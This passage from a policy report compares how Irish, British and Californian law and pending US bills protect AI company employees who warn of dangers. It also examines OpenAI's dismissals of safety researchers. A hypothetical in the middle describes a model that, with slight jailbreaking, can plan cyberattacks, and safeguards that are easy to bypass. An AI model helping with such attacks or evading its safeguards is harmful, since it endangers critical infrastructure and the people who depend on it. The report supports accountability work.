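In London, the internal report does count, because the British act lets a worker who has told her employer then disclose outside the company. She still has to convince a tribunal that going to a newspaper was reasonable. The company will say that she should have tried a regulator, and she can answer that none is responsible for AI safety. She has a good case, but the result is harder to predict than in Dublin because it depends so much on the tribunal's judgment of reasonableness. If the newspaper paid her, she could lose for that reason alone.

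In San Francisco, no statute protects what she told the newspaper. If SB 53 covers her job, she can claim that the company really fired her for the internal report, but the company will point out that it kept her on for four months after that report and fired her only when the article appeared.

Changing one fact can change the result:

| What is different | Dublin | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
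| She told a competent authority six months earlier, and it did nothing | Protected under the first condition | A stronger case that the disclosure was reasonable | SB 53 may protect what she told the attorney general, but not what she told the newspaper |
| The company has not released the model | Weaker, because the danger is less immediate and the AI Act may not apply | Weaker, because the danger may not yet be "likely" | No protection for telling the newspaper |
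| She is a self-employed contractor | The same protection as an employee | Protected only if the law counts her as a worker | No protection |
| She learned of the danger at a job interview, and the company rejected her for speaking out | The same protection as an employee | No protection | No protection |

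## What bills before the US Congress would change

The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect AI company employees from being fired for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but not for telling a newspaper about it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would add AI to the industries that have their own whistleblower laws, such as nuclear energy, which has had one since 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

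### S. 1792, clause by clause

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, whatever their job. It sets no minimum for the company's revenue or computing power. A recruiter at OpenAI would have the same protection as a safety engineer, and so would a radiologist at a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

Workers could report an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. In each case, they would need only a reasonable belief that they are right. An engineer who warns that too many colleagues can copy the model's weights would therefore be protected, and her warning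 might help the company keep its secrets safe.

A whistleblower could report a problem to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes can investigate or fix it. She wouldn't have to tell the company first, which New York's law generally requires.

Under the bill, an employee whose company retaliates against her for a report can complain to the Labor Department. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days, and she didn't cause the delay in bad faith, she can take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. The procedure comes from a law for airline workers. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision, and the company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

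Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, write that the bill sets a time limit of at least six years in some cases, but that limit applies to lawsuits. An employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing, and the airline law allows only 90 days for that. S. 1792 sets no other deadline for the complaint, so she should assume she has 90 days.

An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. No contract could waive these rights. An employer also couldn't make her go through arbitration, a private process that keeps disputes out of open court, before she seeks relief.

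### A dangerous launch that breaks no law

The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the statute that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and that a danger that could arise only in improbable conditions does not qualify. The bill therefore wouldn't clearly protect someone who sees a 1% chance of a disaster. Bullock and Arnold likewise expect that reports of highly speculative harms would go unprotected.

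The standard would still cover many dangers that current law does not. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that a new model, with a little jailbreaking, can plan and execute cyberattacks. The evaluators expect such attacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff believe anyone could easily bypass, and launches the model. In the original example, the company also misrepresents its test results, which might violate SB 53. If it instead said nothing false and followed its own safety framework, the launch would probably be lawful.

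Suppose a safety engineer reports to the US attorney general that a human attacker could direct an AI model to cause a long power cut. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If one attack would do $50 million in damage, it would also fall short of the law's $1 billion threshold, though she could argue that it would meet the alternative threshold by seriously injuring more than 50 people.

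S. 1792 would probably protect her. The tests identify a particular model and a particular kind of attack, and $50 million in damage is substantial in any ordinary sense. Her main difficulty would be the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because the company could say that it did respond, by adding safeguards. Gitau and colleagues point out that no comparable federal law requires a whistleblower to show that her employer's response was inadequate, and they want Congress to delete the phrase.

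The phrase could also make protection depend on when the engineer reports. If she tells her manager on the day of the test, the company has had no chance to respond, so it can argue that it hasn't failed to respond and that her report isn't protected. Her legal position might improve if she waited until the launch, when her warning would be much less useful.

| Report | S. 1792 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
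| The safety engineer reports the launch | Probably protected | Probably not protected |
| A recruiter reports the launch | Probably protected | Not protected |
| The engineer tells her manager on the day of the test | Doubtful | Probably not protected |
| The engineer reports that the model could do $2 billion in damage in one attack, acting on its own | Protected, if the company has done too little about it | Protected |
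| The engineer reports that the company skipped a test its framework promised, but she knows of no danger | Not protected, unless this breaks a federal law | Protected, if the company is a large developer |

S. 1792 covers only breaches of federal law. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover breaches of state AI laws too, because states have passed more AI laws than Congress has. As written, the bill would add to California's protections without replacing them.

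### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as S. 1792 in an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also wrote that the amendment strengthens S. 1792 by adding contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

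The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including the complaint procedure, the double back pay and the ban on waivers. But it defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law, and it covers dangers that break no law only by referring to the statute for federal employees.

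An advantage of the draft's reference to the federal statute is that the statute protects a report of a danger regardless of how the employer has responded, so an engineer could report on the day of the test. The statute also protects employees who help with a colleague's disclosure or refuse to break the law, so the draft may cover them too.

The draft's reference to the federal statute also creates two risks. The statute covers dangers to public health or safety but does not mention national security, and a company could argue that the statute protects only government employees. A court would probably reject that argument, since accepting it would leave the reference with almost no purpose, but a dismissed engineer would have to pay for a lawsuit to settle the question. The draft also omits S. 1792's separate protection for people who report that a model could be stolen.

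The bipartisan AI draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would survive because the draft spares state laws that apply generally. SB 53's ban on retaliation is less safe because, although it regulates employment, it applies only to frontier developers, and one of them might argue that it regulates model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

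The draft would require large developers to hire licensed auditors and give them access to staff, but it doesn't list auditors among the people employees may safely report to. An engineer who volunteered a warning to an auditor would have to argue that the auditor counts as someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate. Congress could fix this by adding licensed auditors to the list. Companies would have little reason to object, because they would have hired the auditors themselves.

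### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The Senate referred S. 1792 to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on May 15, 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* tracker still listed it there in July 2026. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the same bill in the House as H.R. 3460. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

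On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the version of the defence bill that the two chambers had negotiated. It is not yet clear whether that version includes the Grassley-Coons amendment. Senators propose many amendments that never reach the final text, so employees can rely on this one only if it appears there and the bill becomes law.

The Great American AI Act appears to remain a draft. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments among the bill's main requirements, but no protection for employees. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

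Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House draft, the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Their sponsors have emphasised the regulator, and it is unclear whether any would protect employees from retaliation.

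Even without such a clause, these bills would help some staff indirectly. Section 1102.5 protects Californians who report breaches of federal law, and each bill would create new federal rules. If the MONITOR Act passed, California law would protect a recruiter in San Francisco who reported that her company had released a model without the required approval.

Whistleblower protection has wide support but is rarely the first demand. More than 20 organisations signed a letter backing S. 1792, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In September, one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter listing minimum requirements for a federal AI law. They asked for binding standards, independent audits and respect for state laws, and mentioned whistleblower protections only among other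 measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

### What supporters say is missing

S. 1792 would prevent a company from enforcing a contract that forbids employees from making protected reports, but it wouldn't punish the company for imposing one. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already spoken, because someone who doesn't know that her NDA is unenforceable against such a report will stay silent. Gitau and colleagues propose banning such contracts, with a rule modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

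The ban on silencing agreements would need a fine to go with it. The bill's remedies compensate employees for losses from retaliation, but an employee who signs an NDA and keeps quiet has lost no pay. Gitau and colleagues also want companies fined up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for retaliation. The maximum fine for a company with $5 billion in revenue would be $50 million, nearly three times the SEC's largest penalty for a silencing agreement. If Congress applied the same fine to silencing agreements, companies would have a good reason to rewrite them.

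The bill also leaves out many outside testers, because it protects people only from a company that pays them for their work. If an evaluator tests a developer's model under an unpaid partnership, the bill would protect the evaluator's employees from their employer but not from the developer, which could cut off their access after they reported a danger to the government. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This limit is sensible, though it excludes independent researchers who examine public models without an agreement.

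Congress would also have to provide a remedy that suits these testers, because double back pay is worth nothing to someone the developer never paid. A court would need the power to restore a tester's access, at least until she finished the evaluation.

The easiest gap to close in S. 1792 is that it never mentions equity. A court might well apply the bill's ban on discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment" to a company that cancels a critic's vested shares or excludes her from a share sale. But Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to include a sentence that names clawbacks as retaliation, so that nobody in Daniel Kokotajlo's position has to depend on a judge reading it that way.

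The value of double back pay also depends on whether the court counts equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that pay, with half of it in equity, would lose about $836,000 over 18 months out of work. If the court counts both salary and equity, double back pay comes to about $1.67 million. If it counts only salary, she gets about $836,000, so the doubling only makes up for the excluded equity.

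### Objections to wider protection

Bullock and Arnold noticed no substantial resistance to S. 1792 from industry in mid-2025. The bill protects reports only to the government or within the company, so it would not protect an engineer who took a training method to a competitor. This largely avoids a developer's most obvious objection, that a rival could hire one of its engineers and use the law to obtain its trade secrets.

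The bill does less to protect company secrets when an employee reports to Congress. It lets her tell any member and doesn't require her to do so confidentially. The Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company couldn't sue a member who read its training method aloud during debate. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers could limit protection to reports made to a designated office that can handle secrets securely. That would reassure companies, but if the office ignored a warning, the employee would have no other protected way to report the danger. A better rule would let her tell any member of Congress about the danger but send technical records only to the secure office.

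S. 1792 tries to protect secrets by covering only a "lawful act", but this limit may also leave some employees unprotected. Federal law grants immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials only when someone is reporting a suspected violation of law. An engineer who hands over test records to prove a danger that breaks no law may have no immunity, so the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that the bill doesn't protect it. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

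Bullock and Arnold object that protecting reports of broken company policies would lead companies to adopt weaker ones. S. 1792 meets this objection by protecting such reports only if the breach also violates federal law or involves a danger that the company has failed to address. This disadvantages an employee who knows that her company skipped a promised safety test but can't yet show that the model is dangerous, perhaps because nobody ran the test.

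Under the Great American AI Act, auditors would check whether a large developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is adequate. This suggests a way to protect employees who report broken safety promises without encouraging weak policies. A company that weakened its promises so that employees would have less to report would have to explain the change to an auditor.

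## Investigating a suspected leak and deciding on dismissal

A law against retaliation helps an employee only if a court can work out why the company fired her. Companies usually say the employee broke a rule, which is sometimes true, and rarely say they fired her for warning about a problem. A careful investigation makes a company less likely to punish an employee for the warning rather than for breaking the rule, and it gives the company evidence if she sues.

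### A warning and a breach by the same person

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tells her manager on March 2 that the company released a model without the retest its published safety framework requires. On March 20, she emails a summary of the problem to an outside evaluator that already works with the company. The summary includes a diagram of the company's internal network, and she didn't ask for the approval that company rules require before anyone sends such a diagram outside. The security team finds the email on April 6, and the company fires her on April 24.

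Her report to her manager is a protected disclosure because skipping the test probably violates SB 53, but no statute protects her email to the evaluator. The email therefore gave the company a lawful reason to discipline her, but the company may have acted because of the report, which would be unlawful.

### How to investigate

The company should start by preserving records, because some chat systems delete old messages automatically. It needs the email and the access logs, but also anything that might clear the researcher, such as a message in which a team leader told her she could share test results. In the meantime, it can suspend her access to the most sensitive systems while keeping her on full pay.

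An investigator should then write down, in a few lines, which file the researcher is suspected of leaking, to whom and on what date, and which rule that would break. Without this, an inquiry into one email can easily become an inquiry into the researcher's loyalty. If the investigator finds something else, he can add it as a new allegation, which the researcher gets to answer.

The researcher's manager should have no part in the investigation or the decision on dismissal, because her report suggests that he did nothing about the missing test. Having someone else sign the dismissal isn't enough. In *Reeves v. Safeway Stores* (2004), a California appeals court held that a company can be liable when a supervisor with a retaliatory motive starts the process that leads to a dismissal, even if the final decision-maker doesn't know about the motive. If the researcher had accused the chief executive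 or the head of security, the board would need to choose an outside investigator, since everyone inside the company would answer to someone with an interest in the result.

Before anyone decides on a punishment, a lawyer outside the investigation should check whether the researcher has made a protected disclosure. He should look at her messages to managers and ask her directly, but he shouldn't try to identify the author of an anonymous report. If he finds a disclosure, he can review the case himself without telling the decision-maker what she reported, so that the decision-maker can't punish her for it.

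The researcher must also have a real chance to answer, which means seeing the allegation and the main evidence and having a few days to respond, with a lawyer if she wants one. She might say that a colleague had already sent the evaluator the same diagram, with approval. An investigator who only asks her to confirm an existing theory would miss this.

Next, the company should look up what it did in similar cases, including those involving people outside the safety teams, such as a salesperson who showed a customer an unreleased product or an executive who told an investor too much. If those people received a warning, the company needs a good reason to fire the researcher. The reason could be that the document was more sensitive or that the researcher had broken the same rule before.

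The sanction should depend on how much harm the disclosure could do, whether the employee knew the rule and whether anyone can undo the damage. Someone who deliberately copies model weights for a rival should lose their job for a first offense. In the example, the evaluator has promised confidentiality and can delete the diagram, so a written warning and a few months without access to network designs would probably be enough.

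Finally, the company should give the researcher its reasons in writing and let her appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. California law doesn't generally require an employer to explain a dismissal, and some lawyers advise against giving reasons in writing because an employee can use the letter in court. But a company with a good case should still write the letter, because one that names the file and the rule is much better evidence than an explanation the company produces after she has sued.

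At-will employment lets a US company skip nearly all these steps. The California Supreme Court described similar steps in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), but for employers who have promised to dismiss staff only for good cause. Such an employer must honestly and reasonably conclude that the misconduct happened, after an appropriate investigation and a chance for the employee to respond, but doesn't have to prove it. In Britain, a tribunal can increase an unfairly dismissed worker's compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored an official code that calls for an investigation, a hearing and an appeal.

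### How a California court tests the reason

Many US retaliation cases follow a test that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The employee presents facts that suggest retaliation, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the employee then has to prove that the reason is a pretext. This is hard if the reason is true, as it is in the example, where the researcher did send the diagram.

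Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code makes retaliation easier for a dismissed employee to prove. She has to show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons, so she can win even if its stated reason is true.

Some courts kept using the older test until *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold PPG's paint in Lowe's stores, alleged that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. A federal judge ruled against him because he hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court, answering a question from the federal appeals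 court, held that section 1102.6 applied and that Lawson didn't have to show pretext.

"Clear and convincing" means highly probable. Courts don't attach a number to it, but numbers help show how it differs from "more likely than not." Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the researcher's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 65% chance that the company would have fired her without it. She has met her burden, because she only had to show that her claim was more likely than not. The company would win under that standard too, but few people would call 65% highly probable, so it has not met its burden.

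Since 2024, California law has also presumed in the employee's favour if the employer acts against them within 90 days of the protected activity (Labor Code section 98.6, which covers reports under section 1102.5). The company fired the researcher 53 days after her report, so the presumption would apply. The company can rebut it with evidence, for example that the people who fired her did not know about her report.

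SB 53 uses the same two steps as section 1102.6, but it is in a separate chapter of the Labor Code that section 98.6 doesn't mention. A covered employee who warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law may therefore lack the presumption.

Small changes to the example could change the result:

| What is different | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The company only warned two engineers who had sent similar diagrams outside | The company probably loses, because it can't show that it would have fired her anyway |
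| It fired both engineers, and an independent panel that didn't know about her report decided her case | The company probably wins |
| It fires her on June 15, 105 days after her report | She loses the presumption and has to prove that her report contributed, but the company's burden stays the same |
| After firing her, it discovers that she had also copied 300 confidential files | The discovery doesn't justify the dismissal, but it may reduce what she can recover |
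| She had warned her manager about a lawful danger that SB 53 doesn't cover | She probably loses, even if the company fired her for the warning |

The result in the fourth row follows *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a US Supreme Court case about an employee who had copied confidential papers to protect herself. Her employer learned of the copying only after dismissing her. The court said that the employer couldn't have acted for a reason it didn't know about. A company that fires first and investigates afterwards therefore can't use what it finds to defend the decision.

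Employers have won under section 1102.6. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), an appeals court ruled for a county that had dismissed a probationary employee after she complained about her duties. The court found the evidence of her insubordination strong enough to show that the county would have dismissed her even without the complaint.

### OpenAI's account of the October 2026 dismissals

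Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI said on October 1 that its investigation had confirmed the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company mentioned a number of violations but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

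The company gave NPR a little more detail, saying that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). "More than once" could mean that each researcher broke the rules repeatedly, or that each did so once. If the mishandling went "beyond" the work with the evaluator, some of it presumably involved that work.

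On October 9, after the researchers had published a letter, OpenAI repeated that it had acted "after a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims* (2026) reports that the company also said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Two days earlier, an unnamed research leader had told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and didn't fire people for raising concerns.

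OpenAI has legitimate reasons to say so little publicly. Details could reveal the information it was trying to protect, and a false public accusation could lead to a defamation suit. Neither reason would stop it from giving the researchers a detailed explanation in private.

### What the three researchers say

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody explained what he had said or done, or when, and that "nothing was put in writing". The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

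Korbak's job involved close contact with METR. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time", and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. OpenAI says the policies were clear. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule about sensitive information but hadn't explained how it applied to an investigator with access to the company's internal records.

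Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that humans can still follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. He adds in the letter that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, that he checked in with his managers throughout, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sending them.

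The reason Wang reports for her firing did not involve outside groups. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting work and, by her account, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's emails appeared alongside her own in her inbox. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

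The researchers also responded to accusations that OpenAI has not made publicly. On September 1, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and concerns about monitoring it. All three deny being the article's source and say it undermined their work. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. They call this a mistaken assumption and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

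Balesni called the dismissals pretextual and invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. Wang warned colleagues that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. None of the three answered NPR's requests for an interview, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### What is still undisclosed

OpenAI has not said publicly what each researcher did, which documents or messages were involved, who received them, which rules the researchers broke or what harm followed. The Bloomberg report that Nolan cites, about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, strengthens the company's case if true, but it doesn't establish who shared the information or whether the recipient was already authorised to see it.

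Neither side appears to have published further evidence since mid-October, and no lawsuit by the researchers seems to have become public by early December. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside assessors working inside the company. This weighs against the theory that OpenAI fired the three researchers to get rid of METR, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly.

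### How the case compares with a sound procedure

| Step | What the public accounts establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | OpenAI says it investigated thoroughly | Whether it kept records that might support the researchers, such as Wang's requests to IT |
| Define the breach | OpenAI's public statements name a broad category, the mishandling of sensitive information | Whether investigators wrote down specific allegations |
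| Separate the investigators | The head of safety told Korbak that the company no longer trusted him | Who investigated and decided, and whether the researchers had criticised any of them |
| Check for protected disclosures | OpenAI says the firings were not about safety concerns | Whether the researchers had made a protected disclosure and whether anyone checked |
| Hear the employee | The researchers say nobody raised the board-level memo with them | Whether OpenAI interviewed them about its other allegations |
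| Compare similar cases | The letter describes conduct that was normal a month earlier | How OpenAI treated others who shared information outside |
| Choose a proportionate sanction | OpenAI dismissed all three | How serious each breach was and whether it considered a lesser penalty |
| Give written reasons | Korbak says he received none | Whether Balesni and Wang received any |

The lack of a written explanation is the most worrying problem. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI objected to a message he sent to METR but he can't tell which one, so he can't correct a mistake or accept that he made one. His colleagues can't learn from the case either. The letter asks OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

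A company that has just dismissed someone with access to sensitive records has good reason to take their badge immediately, whether or not the dismissal was fair. Google and xAI both regretted trusting a departing engineer's word. Korbak's departure with a guard at the door was unpleasant, but it is weaker evidence of an unfair dismissal than it looks.

Much of the dispute should be easy to check inside OpenAI. The IT department should have Wang's requests, the executive would remember whether she reported the email, and Balesni's managers would know what he had told them. Korbak's messages to METR should still exist. An independent investigator with access to these people and records could probably resolve most of the factual questions within a few weeks.

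A court might never reach those questions, because section 1102.6 applies only if the researchers made a protected disclosure. Their public accounts describe contact with outside groups and disagreement over how to keep models monitorable, which may not qualify. If they made no protected disclosure, OpenAI could have fired them on a pretext without breaking that law.

### The dismissals of 2024

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He has since given a detailed account of his dismissal.

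Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did not adequately protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets, particularly from the Chinese government. After a major security incident, he sent it to members of the board. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he received "an official HR warning" for sending it, and that HR called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

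He said that before dismissing him, the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and security, the superalignment team's loyalty, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman. If this is right, the interviews went far beyond a suspected leak. Questions about contacts with outsiders can help an investigator, but an employee's views on security don't show whether he sent anyone a confidential document.

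OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with outside researchers about six months earlier. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI also told him, according to Mowshowitz's post, that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo.

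If someone at OpenAI really said that, it would be strong evidence that the memo was a contributing factor in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. But he would also have needed to show that the memo was a protected disclosure. Weak security doesn't necessarily break any law, and SB 53 didn't exist yet, so he might have lost even with direct evidence of retaliation.

Employers commonly punish a second offence more severely than a first. If a company counts a warning for writing to the board as the first offence, it turns a legitimate report into a reason for dismissal, even if it acts without malice. Someone therefore needs to check earlier warnings as well as the latest breach.

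Mowshowitz wrote in June 2024 that he had seen no denial from OpenAI. A month later, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security and said the company had told its board about the incident before he joined. Neither Izmailov nor OpenAI seems to have explained publicly what he allegedly leaked, so his case can't support either side's interpretation.

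### The executive who opposed a product

In early 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI also denied that her departure was related to any issue she had raised.

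This case has little in common with the alleged leaks. A company has to take a discrimination complaint seriously, even if the accused is a prominent critic of a product. The colleague who complained also has an interest in a fair investigation. To judge the dismissal, an outsider would need to know what he alleged and when, whether anyone who wanted the product influenced the investigation, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints. None of this seems to be public.

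Even proof that OpenAI fired her for opposing the product might not have helped her in court. Adult material is generally legal, so section 1102.5 would have protected her only if she objected to a legal violation, such as a failure to keep minors out.

### What outsiders can infer from several dismissals

Press reports can't show how often OpenAI fires other staff for similar breaches, so the six dismissals in under three years, all of people who worked on safety or had done so, may not be the pattern they appear to be. Outsiders learn of dismissals mostly when they are newsworthy, and a dispute about safety is more newsworthy than a salesperson forwarding a price list.

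Suppose a company has 300 safety researchers and fires 1% of its staff each year for mishandling information. Even without retaliation, it will fire three safety researchers in an average year if they break the rules as often as everyone else, and six if their work with outside groups makes them twice as likely to break the rules.

The same facts also fit a company that does retaliate. Such a company would probably wait until a critic broke a rule and then enforce that rule strictly, so that it could cite a true reason for the dismissal. Neither several well-documented breaches nor several dismissed critics would therefore be enough to show whether a company retaliates.

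Outsiders could learn much more from comparing how the company treats similar breaches. Suppose it caught ten safety researchers and ten salespeople sending confidential files outside without approval. If it fired eight of the researchers and one of the salespeople, it would need to justify the difference. The researchers' files might have been more sensitive, but an independent reviewer could check that.

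In 2024 and again in 2026, OpenAI fired researchers after disputes over what they could share with outside experts. Each time, one of them said he had removed the sensitive parts first. Whoever was right, the company had two and a half years to write a rule that its safety staff and investigators would understand the same way.

OpenAI could still ask its board's safety committee to appoint an outside investigator for the autumn cases. Without publishing any secrets, the investigator could report whether the rules were clear, whether the three employees had a chance to answer every allegation, and whether others had kept their jobs after doing the same thing.

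## Resigning, speaking publicly and going to outside groups

An employee who has reported a danger to her managers and to a regulator may find that neither acts, perhaps because the danger breaks no law. She can still sign a letter with colleagues, resign and say why, testify to a legislature, talk to a reporter or consult an outside safety group. In the United States, the law protects most of these actions less than it protects a report to an official, so she has to be careful about what she says.

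| Option | What it can achieve | Main risk | What she can usually say without revealing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint letter | Shows that many staff share a concern | Managers see who signed | Demands, and reasons based on public facts |
| Resignation with a public statement | Public attention, and freedom from the threat of dismissal | She loses her income, her unvested equity and her view of what happens next | Why she left and what she thinks of the company |
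| Testimony | Lawmakers can put her claims to the company in public | She answers an unexpected question too fully | The same, with an offer to discuss confidential details in private |
| The press | Can force a company to respond within hours | Dismissal or a lawsuit, if the company identifies her | Opinions, and pointers to public evidence |
| Outside safety group | Experts can judge whether the danger is real | The company treats the conversation as a leak | General technical questions, and subjects the company has approved |

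Resigning doesn't end an employee's duty of confidentiality. A former employee can call her old company reckless and cite its published reports. But if she says that it skipped a safety test last month, she may be breaking her NDA, even though that fact wouldn't help anyone copy a model.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this problem, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements, they wrote, left them free to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring them. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in full:

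1. A company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

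Under the fourth principle, the signatories agreed to use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but they wanted to remain free to go straight to the public until then.

Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for giving few details, but acknowledged that their agreements might explain this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given up his equity to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, made one specific complaint in The New York Times. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Outsiders could check this claim, unlike the letter's general warnings. Microsoft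 denied the claim, but later acknowledged to the newspaper that it had run small tests before a joint safety board reviewed them.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to its anonymous hotline. Google didn't respond to requests for comment, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. William Saunders, a signatory, testified to the US Senate that September. AIWI credits the case with influencing SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The case probably helped, but an earlier California bill had already included whistleblower protections.

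### Is disclosure itself dangerous?

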